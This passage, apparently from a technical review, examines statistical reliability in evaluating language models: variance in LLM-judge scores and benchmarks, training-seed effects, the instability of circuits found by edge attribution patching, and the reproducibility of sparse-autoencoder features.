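Newer models are also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Messing cites BrittleBench (Romanou and colleagues, 2026), in which changes that preserved the input's meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in performance and altered model rankings in 63% of cases.

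### What item-only standard errors still measure

Evan Miller's 2024 paper on error bars helped establish the use of standard errors in model evaluations when many benchmarks reported none. An item-only standard error correctly measures the uncertainty from sampling questions under one fixed configuration. Its paired version is the right one for testing which of two models does better with a given prompt.

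A confidence interval that accounts only for question sampling can still rule out weak evidence for a broader claim. Messing cites an analysis in which only 22.6% of model pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard, which has 500. If a difference is too small to distinguish from question-sampling noise, allowing for other prompts and judges will rarely make it clearer.

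To see when these intervals fail, Messing calculated a naive 95% interval for each of the 45 combinations of wording, temperature and judge (or tested model, for MMLU), then checked whether it contained the average over all the combinations. For MMLU, the target was the average for that combination's model.

| Task | Naive interval | Interval with all sources |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 80% | 93% |
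| Ideology ratings | 49% | 93% |

On MMLU, the naive intervals contained the target as often as the full ones, although they were less than half as wide. Wording made little difference to two of the three models, so a single wording usually gave a result close to the average. Every combination used the same items as the target, so these percentages reflect only the effect of the configuration, not the sampling of questions.

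A small variance component can cause a large error. In the ideology ratings, differences in the judges' overall strictness made up only 1.7% of the variance in single ratings, but the published components imply a typical shift of about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. That is larger than the naive standard error of about 0.085 for the average of 150 responses. A developer could also exploit such shifts by reporting only the most favourable configuration.

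### Repeated runs and temperature zero

Repeated runs matter most when someone relies on a single score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single scores that comes from consistent differences between the answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining 42% and 23% was noise, so the difference between a single score of 8 and a single score of 9 meant little. Averaging over hundreds of answers would cancel most of this noise.

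Scores on small tests can vary widely with the sampling seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. But if the answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the highest figures may be gaps between the best and worst runs. Even so, one extra correct answer on this test adds 3.3 points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

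Setting the temperature to zero can hide the noise. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked three small models to choose the best of five answers, repeating each request 100 times. Reliability across the repeats ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, with no consistent trend. At zero it was exactly 1, because each judge always made the same choice, whether or not that choice was good.

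In other setups, identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab traced such differences to the server's load, and Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that numerical precision, batch size and the type of processor could together shift accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Messing's model counts this variation as part of the remainder. But if the whole study runs on one server with one setup, some of these effects stay constant and don't appear in the remainder. Researchers should report the serving software, batch size and numerical precision, and repeat some requests on another setup if the claim extends beyond their own.

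### When a reliability coefficient describes the answers

Ratings can agree closely between runs and still generalize poorly to other prompts and models. In Kishore's simulated language ratings, repeated runs of one configuration had a median agreement of 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 when differences between prompts and models were included as error. Five runs of the same configuration would raise the coefficient to 0.78, while four requests spread over two prompts and two models would raise it to 0.88. The simulation can't establish how real judges behave, but it shows why agreement between runs is a poor substitute for varying the prompt and model.

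Item response theory, another method from educational testing, offers a way to separate the quality of an answer from the behaviour of the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models the same judging instructions in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They modelled the chance that answer *j* receives a score of at least *k* under version *p* as

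P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(*p*) × (θ(*j*) − β(*p*, *k*))]).

Here θ is the answer's underlying quality, β is the quality needed for a 50% chance of reaching score *k*, and α is how sharply the version separates answers on either side of that threshold. If α is 2 and θ is half a unit above β, the chance of reaching *k* is 73%.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of estimated quality among answers with the same score changes between versions of the prompt. It is a standard deviation divided by a mean, so lower is better, and they accept values below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty in each estimate. They accept values above 0.7.

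Prompt consistency and marginal reliability can disagree. When AI judges scored AI-generated images, their prompt consistency values ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, all outside the accepted range, but their marginal reliabilities ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Their scores distinguished the images clearly even though small edits to the prompt changed how they used the scale. The correlation with human scores was close to zero, so the judges' scores probably reflected something other than the quality people saw.

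Choi and colleagues interpret low marginal reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that this kind of coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ. In its main test, a judge used ten-point checklists to mark short science answers whose correct marks were known. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same coefficient.

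A simulation in the same paper held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how widely the answers varied in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. This range is a strong argument against using any fixed threshold, including 0.7, to decide whether a model can judge. When correct labels are available, researchers can calculate the coefficient for both sets of marks and report the judge's errors directly. The judge in this test accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, which is much more useful than the coefficient of 0.522.

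### Averaging judges and shared bias

Averaging several judges can improve accuracy as well as precision. In the propaganda audit, nine people decided which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured, and Messing compared their majority verdicts with those of AI judges. A single configuration of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80.2%, better than 73% of the single configurations.

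The improvement amounts to about two responses out of 50, and the best single configuration still did better. But a researcher without human labels wouldn't know which configuration that was. The variation between configurations also helped locate mistakes. Accuracy was 100% for the third of responses with the least variation, 79% for the middle third and 55% for the third with the most. If the budget for human raters is limited, it would be sensible to send them the responses on which the configurations disagree most.

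Averaging judges' scores helps because their separate errors partly cancel, but the errors they share remain. *Knowledge without Wisdom* tested 16 models on transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings of the teaching correlated more strongly with one another than with expert ratings. Keeping only unanimous ratings often made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned, as did giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge. Measures of pupils' learning are noisy, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but agreement between models was clearly poor evidence that they were right.

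A variance decomposition can't detect a bias shared by every judge, because the bias looks like a real difference between answers. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making the models, but not the human raters, reward longer texts. The models' average rating rose 0.23 points more than the human average for each standard deviation in length. The two averages still had a correlation of 0.88, and none of the usual reliability or agreement checks revealed the bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between the two averages with text length, which requires human scores and a guess about what the bias might be.

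### Training the model again

A released model has one fixed set of weights, so its training seed isn't a source of error in claims about that model. The seed is a source of error in claims that a training method improves scores, because another run of the method would produce a different model.

Recent evidence suggests that the seed has a modest effect on a model's average score across many tests after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers, which a study with two or three seeds could easily miss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters.

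Scores on individual tests vary more, especially after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on two collections of language tests. On one test, the variance in accuracy reached 18.2, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the margin from question sampling was ±3.4 points, and retraining moved scores about twice as much. The software always chose the most probable token, so randomness in the answers couldn't explain the difference.

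How much scores vary between seeds also depends on the property being tested. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with three seeds and measured cognitive biases, such as a preference for options that sound certain. The bias scores varied somewhat more than MMLU scores, and for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. A study that used only one seed could have reported such a bias as either present or absent.

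A study that compares two training methods can remove some of this variation by using the same seeds for both, if the paired runs share starting weights or data order. The 3-billion-parameter study did this when testing a method that first trains the model on artificial sequences of brackets. Baseline scores differed by up to 0.5 points between seeds, while the gains from the method were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Three pairs are too few to estimate the variance well, but a gain of that size in every pair is much better evidence than the same gain in a single pair.

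## Circuits found from samples of prompts

Researchers choose the connections in a circuit by averaging over a sample of prompts, so another sample may give a different circuit. They can't detect this difference by measuring faithfulness, because two circuits that share few connections can both reproduce a behaviour well. Researchers have to repeat the search with different prompts to find out how much the circuit depends on them.

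### From one connection to a circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, where later components can read it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 such connections between components. Circuit discovery is the search for the few that produce a particular behaviour.

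Take the earlier prompt about Mary and John, which ends "John gave an apple to". It comes from a task called indirect object identification. The researcher pairs this clean prompt with an altered one in which Alice gives the apple, so that the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". The search then has six steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and subtract the score of "John" from that of "Mary". Suppose the gap is 4.
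2. Run the model on the altered prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but make one connection carry its value from the altered prompt. Suppose the gap falls to 3.2.
4. Record the change, −0.8, as the effect of that connection on this prompt.
5. Repeat this for every connection and every pair of prompts, and average the effects of each connection.
6. Keep the connections with the largest average effects, positive or negative, down to some cut-off.

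Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of connection *e* as

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = *Y*(*x*, with *e* carrying its value from *x*′) − *Y*(*x*),

where *x* is the clean prompt, *x*′ the altered prompt and *Y* the gap in scores. The quantity of interest is the average of *S* over all the prompts that represent the task, but a researcher has only the average over a sample.

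### Estimating the effects with gradients

Calculating every effect exactly takes too long for most models. Méloux and colleagues' formula gives about 65 million runs of GPT-2 small for 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates every connection's effect on a prompt from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates how fast the gap would change with a slight change in each activation, which is called the gradient. EAP multiplies the gradient at the clean prompt by the difference between the altered and clean activations.

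EAP works well only if the gap changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the gap rises by 1 for each unit of an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, swapping in the altered value lowers the gap by 2. But the gradient at the clean prompt is 0, so EAP's estimate of the connection's effect is also 0.

EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts and multiplies it by the total change in the activation, which is 3 here. If the activation is 0, 1 and 2 at three such points, the gradients are 1, 1 and 0, and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. The estimate can be wrong if the activation changes unevenly between the prompts. If it is 0, 2 and 2.5 at the three points, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, and the estimate is 1 instead of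 2.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step. Here that gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. They prove that when a behaviour is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true contributions, whereas EAP-IG can rank a smaller contribution above a larger one. Real models combine branches in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee that CEAP finds the right circuit in them.

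### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small for two tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the existing variation across prompts.

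Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. With 100 prompts, the standard error of an average effect would be about 5% of the mean for exact effects and 10% or more for EAP. That might be precise enough if the average were the final result, but the cut-off uses it to decide whether to keep each connection. When the connections on either side of the cut-off differ by less than the standard error, a new sample can easily swap them. The selection procedure may also remove connections left without an input or an output, so one swap can remove several connections.

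The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 100 connections share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections, and 0.8 means about 89%.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids the cut-off by comparing the rankings of all the scores. If the rankings agree but the circuits differ, the cut-off probably caused the difference. However, most connections have almost no effect, and their order, which doesn't matter, can dominate the rank correlation.

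### Changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples from one dataset, on freshly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the whole model give different answers.

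| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh data | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
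| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **Average** | **0.56** | **0.79** | **0.80** | **0.44** | **0.30** |

Surprisingly, the bootstrap gives the lowest overlap. Its samples all come from one dataset, so one would expect its circuits to resemble each other at least as much as circuits from separate datasets do. The missing paraphrase figures don't explain the difference, because the gap is wider on the five rows that have all three figures, where the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

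Repeated prompts alone shouldn't lower the overlap this much. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts and the rest are repeats, so one unusual prompt may count three or four times. But if a connection's effect has variance σ² across *n* prompts, its average over a bootstrap sample has a variance of almost exactly σ²/*n*, the same as its average over a fresh sample of *n* prompts. The repeats do make each bootstrap circuit a worse estimate of the circuit for the whole task, because they add a second round of sampling error to that of the original dataset.

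A more likely explanation is that the original and fresh datasets differ in size or content. On the indirect-object task in Llama, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on fresh data, and repeating some prompts is unlikely to cause such a large difference. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But fresh datasets contain sampling noise too, so the comparison doesn't support their suggestion. A better test would generate many datasets of equal size from one source and compare them with bootstrap samples of one of them.

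### Overlap by chance and the threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight rows in the table, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this criterion, and its circuit has only one connection. The circuit found for the same task with another version of EAP-IG has 21 connections, none of which is that one.

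The threshold is also much stricter for small circuits. EAP-IG kept seven connections on the indirect-object task in Llama. If one of the seven is replaced, the overlap falls to 6/8, or 0.75, and the circuit fails. A circuit of 100 connections could have 11 replaced and still pass.

Large circuits can score well by chance. Suppose two circuits each contain *k* connections chosen at random from *N*. Each connection in the first has a probability of *k*/*N* of being in the second, so they share about *k*²/*N*. The number in either circuit is about 2*k* − *k*²/*N*, and dividing gives

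expected overlap ≈ *k* / (2*N* − *k*).

For 100 of 1,000 connections this is 0.05, and for 500 of 1,000 it is 0.33.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three samples of prompts in six models. However, it compares whole components instead of connections, and each circuit keeps 70% of the components. In Llama-3.2-1B that is 371 of 528, and two random circuits of that size have an expected overlap of 0.54. One way to correct for chance is to calculate (overlap − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 for random circuits and 1 for identical ones. This correction lowers the overlap of the Llama circuit for indirect objects from 0.83 to 0.64. The GPT-2 circuit for the same task has only about 20 of 32,491 connections, so its bootstrap overlap of 0.67 hardly changes. Only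 the Llama circuit would meet the threshold of 0.8 before correction, although the two corrected scores are about the same.

Overlap also cannot reach 1 when two circuits differ in size. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, changing the settings of EAP-IG reduced the overlap to 0.086, and they describe the two circuits as almost disjoint. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so the overlap would have been 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller.

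### The variance of a set

To compute variance components for circuits, which are sets of connections, a researcher can write each circuit as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each connection it includes. If a connection appears in a proportion *p* of circuits, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total variance is the sum of these variances over all connections, and two circuits drawn at random differ, on average, in twice that number of connections.

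This gives a simple way to separate facets. Suppose circuits of 100 connections disagree about 20 connections on average when they come from different prompts in the same template, and about 80 when they come from different templates. Halving these figures gives variances of 10 and 40. The sample of prompts therefore contributes 10 and the template contributes 40 − 10 = 30, or 75% of the total. The corresponding Jaccard indices, 0.82 and 0.43, can't be subtracted this way because their denominators differ. With more facets, the researcher can estimate the components for each connection, as for any other yes/no score, and add them up across connections. It is best to fix the size of the circuits first, or differences in size will count as disagreement about connections.

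Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small by varying the data and the method together. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and seven appeared in more than 70%. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. As in any multiverse analysis, these frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes. The *CIRCUS* tests covered only short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

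*Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if its estimated probability of selection passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. In image models, the resulting circuits were very similar across 40 runs. Leaving out borderline components makes a circuit more repeatable almost by definition, so researchers also need to check that it still reproduces the behaviour.

Decomposing the variance of a single property of a circuit, such as its size, is easier but can mislead. Mahale used REML to decompose the variance of the logarithm of circuit size and attributed 79% of it to the interaction between how connections were disabled and which kind of altered prompt was used. The metric used to choose the circuit accounted for only 0.7%, yet it had a larger effect than any other choice on where in the model an analyst would conclude the behaviour came from.

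### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

Wu and colleagues separate three kinds of variance that other studies often mix. Resampling variance comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, rephrasing variance comes from changing the template, and sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

To measure resampling variance, they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, with no repeats within a sample, found a circuit from each, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They kept templates separate and tested four models on three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the behaviour about equally well. At least some of the resampling variance therefore comes from the estimator, and a better estimator can remove that part.

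One study of rephrasing identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from a mixture of templates. In GPT-2 small, the verb-agreement templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group but almost none across groups. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They averaged each circuit over a whole dataset, and such averages can be similar even if the individual prompts use different circuits. They also didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

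Some of these templates differ in more than wording. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb must agree with the first noun, but after "The teachers the parent" it must agree with the second. When Wu and colleagues applied the circuit from the first sentence to the second, the difference in probability between the right and wrong verb forms fell from +0.12 to −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong form. The circuit from the second sentence still worked on the first, where the difference fell only from 0.35 to 0.26. One could reasonably call these two tasks, but the result is still a serious problem for anyone who averages over both sentences and calls the outcome "the" verb-agreement circuit.

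Training a model with most of its weights set to zero didn't make the templates share a circuit. On a task about closing quotation marks in Python, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. This seems too strong, since the number of possible exam questions is also unlimited and researchers deal with that by sampling them. If templates fall into a few groups, researchers could find most of the circuits from a moderate sample.

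The third kind of variance comes mostly from dividing by small numbers. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance of faithfulness from 1. For one prompt it was about 20, although most prompts from the same template had low values. Suppose changing the altered prompt to the clean one raises the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers by 0.01 in the whole model and 0.21 in the circuit. The two effects differ by only 0.20, but unfaithfulness is |1 − 0.21/0.01| = 20. The worst values usually came from prompts where the whole model barely responded to the change.

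They therefore judge this variance largely benign, and recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. If a second prompt changes the whole model by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.45, the average unfaithfulness is about 10, but adding first gives |1 − 0.66/0.51| = 0.29. This is a sensible correction for tiny denominators, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they partly do here, so the typical size of the error on single prompts is worth reporting too.

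### Changing the method as well as the prompts

Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, combining seven choices that published tools offer. These included how to score connections, how to disable them, and which metric and sample of prompts to use. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of circuits had a median overlap of 0.04 and a mean overlap of 0.14.

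Differences in circuit size explain part of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and about 18% of pairs combined one of the smallest with one of the largest. Such pairs can't have an overlap above 0.001. Two random circuits of the median size, 200 connections, would have an expected overlap of only 0.003, so the circuits agree far more than they would by chance.

Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Two combinations of choices gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late layers. Using the same metric throughout would reduce the 73% to 59%, while using the same sample of prompts would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage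 points.

Among pairs of equal size, discovered circuits gave different statements 27% of the time and random ones 42%. The discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections but less consistent from 500 to 2,000, and circuits of 10 connections accounted for 87% of the disagreements between discovered circuits of equal size. When pairs of different sizes were included, random circuits disagreed 68% of the time, which was less often than the discovered ones. That comparison is misleading because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always produces the same statement.

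The study covers one model and one task, so these percentages may not apply to others. But it shows that reasonable analysts could report contradictory locations for the same behaviour, even on the most studied task.

### A bad estimator or several valid circuits?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Either can occur without the other. With enough prompts, EAP-IG would return the same circuit every time, but a different circuit might reproduce the behaviour equally well. High overlap between circuits found from different samples is therefore not evidence that only one circuit can reproduce the behaviour.

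Several of the unstable circuits in their study performed poorly. The verb-agreement circuits in Llama disagreed with the whole model on about three-quarters of prompts, so their differences can't show that the model has several valid circuits. The same applies to many of Mahale's smallest circuits, which chose the right one of two names only about half the time. Mahale found that circuits were right on largely unrelated sets of prompts, with agreement only 0.015 above chance on a scale where 1 is perfect. The circuits therefore can't all be versions of one mechanism, but much of the disagreement could come from circuits that don't work.

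*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a single task can have several valid circuits. Its main task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were in the model's training data. Makou, Niu and colleagues found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They removed connections one at a time, rather than using gradients, and kept each removal that barely changed the output.

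Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one group also found different circuits that did the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two. The main tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

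They also found that the method used to test a circuit can hide its faults. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Testing each circuit on the other circuit's prompts, with only its selected connections active, helps to tell the explanations apart. If a circuit fails on new prompts of its own kind, the problem is probably the estimator or the cut-off. If both circuits work on both sets of prompts, they may describe the same mechanism in different ways. If a circuit works on its own kind of prompt but fails on the other, as the senators' circuit did on the sentence about teachers, the model probably handles the two kinds at least partly differently, and averaging across them would hide the difference.

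How much the instability matters depends on what the researcher wants from the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found from two samples of sycophancy examples had an overlap of only 0.58, but their steering vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Researchers who only need the vector can therefore tolerate a degree of change in the connections that would undermine a claim that those connections are the model's mechanism.

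## Sparse-autoencoder features and their written explanations

The components of a circuit are parts of the model, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are created by training the SAE, and another training run may produce different ones. A feature's explanation score also depends on choices such as which example texts its description is based on.

### How an SAE is trained

An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder converts that list into an approximation of the activation, *ĥ*:

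*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of learned numbers, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each feature has a row in *E*, which determines when it switches on, and a column in *D*, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of *D* make up the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.

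A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU SAE sets only negative strengths to zero, and its training adds a penalty for the total strength of the active features. Both start from random weights, and many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the seed can determine which dictionary training produces.

### How a feature gets a description and a score

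The table lists the facets that enter at each step of the procedure studied in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | Facets |
|---|---|
| Train the SAE | Training seed, design, number of features, amount of text |
| Collect texts that activate the feature | Corpus, random draw of texts |
| Have a language model, the explainer, describe what the texts share | Explainer, instructions, wording of the description |
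| Choose test texts, only some of which activate the feature | Corpus, random draw of texts |
| Have another model, the scorer, predict activations from the description | Scorer, instructions |
| Compare the predictions with the real activations | Metric |

The test texts should differ from those the explainer saw, or the score will be too generous.

Van der Ben and colleagues used four metrics. Simulation measures the correlation between the scorer's predictions of how strongly the feature activates and the real strengths. Detection measures the chance that the scorer ranks an activating text above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. Fuzzing works like detection, but the scorer judges whether marks in a text pick out the right tokens. Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that fit the description.

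### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the pairs' average similarity. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the matching once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

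By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Some of the unshared features had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one were still missing from all of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being missing from another SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur in almost every SAE, while others hardly ever recur.

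In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They estimated each feature's reappearance probability, which is the share of the other SAEs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average was about 0.75. They classed 52% of features as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

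The average of 0.75 and the 42% both measure how likely a feature is to recur in one other SAE. But Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders and used a different model with smaller dictionaries, so the gap has several possible causes. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features in TopK SAEs. This average is not the share of features that recur. For example, it would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45.

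### What makes features recur

The design of the SAE matters a great deal. These results from Gerasimov and colleagues are for one layer of GPT-2:

| Design | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

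ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct activations least well. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, though. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, matches the explained variance of the last TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features, although it uses more features per token.

Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as they added features to the dictionary or raised *k*, and rose with longer training. But in the GPT-2 study, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

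Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three values of *k*. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The stable share was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At 256, most features rarely activated, but even among the features that did activate, only about 16% were stable.

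Lim and colleagues also found that they could screen features using six statistics from a single SAE, which ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

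All three studies kept the order of the training data fixed, so they measured only the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. A claim about a training recipe should also account for new data in a new order, which would probably lower the overlap.

### Similar dictionaries for different models

These studies compared SAEs trained on a single model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared SAEs trained on separate models, including nine versions of Pythia-70m trained with different seeds. In the intermediate layers, at least 98% of features had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary with a decoder cosine above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60°). Their average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

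An SAE from one model could not reconstruct another model's activations. From layer 2 onwards, explained variance was negative, meaning the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, and explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

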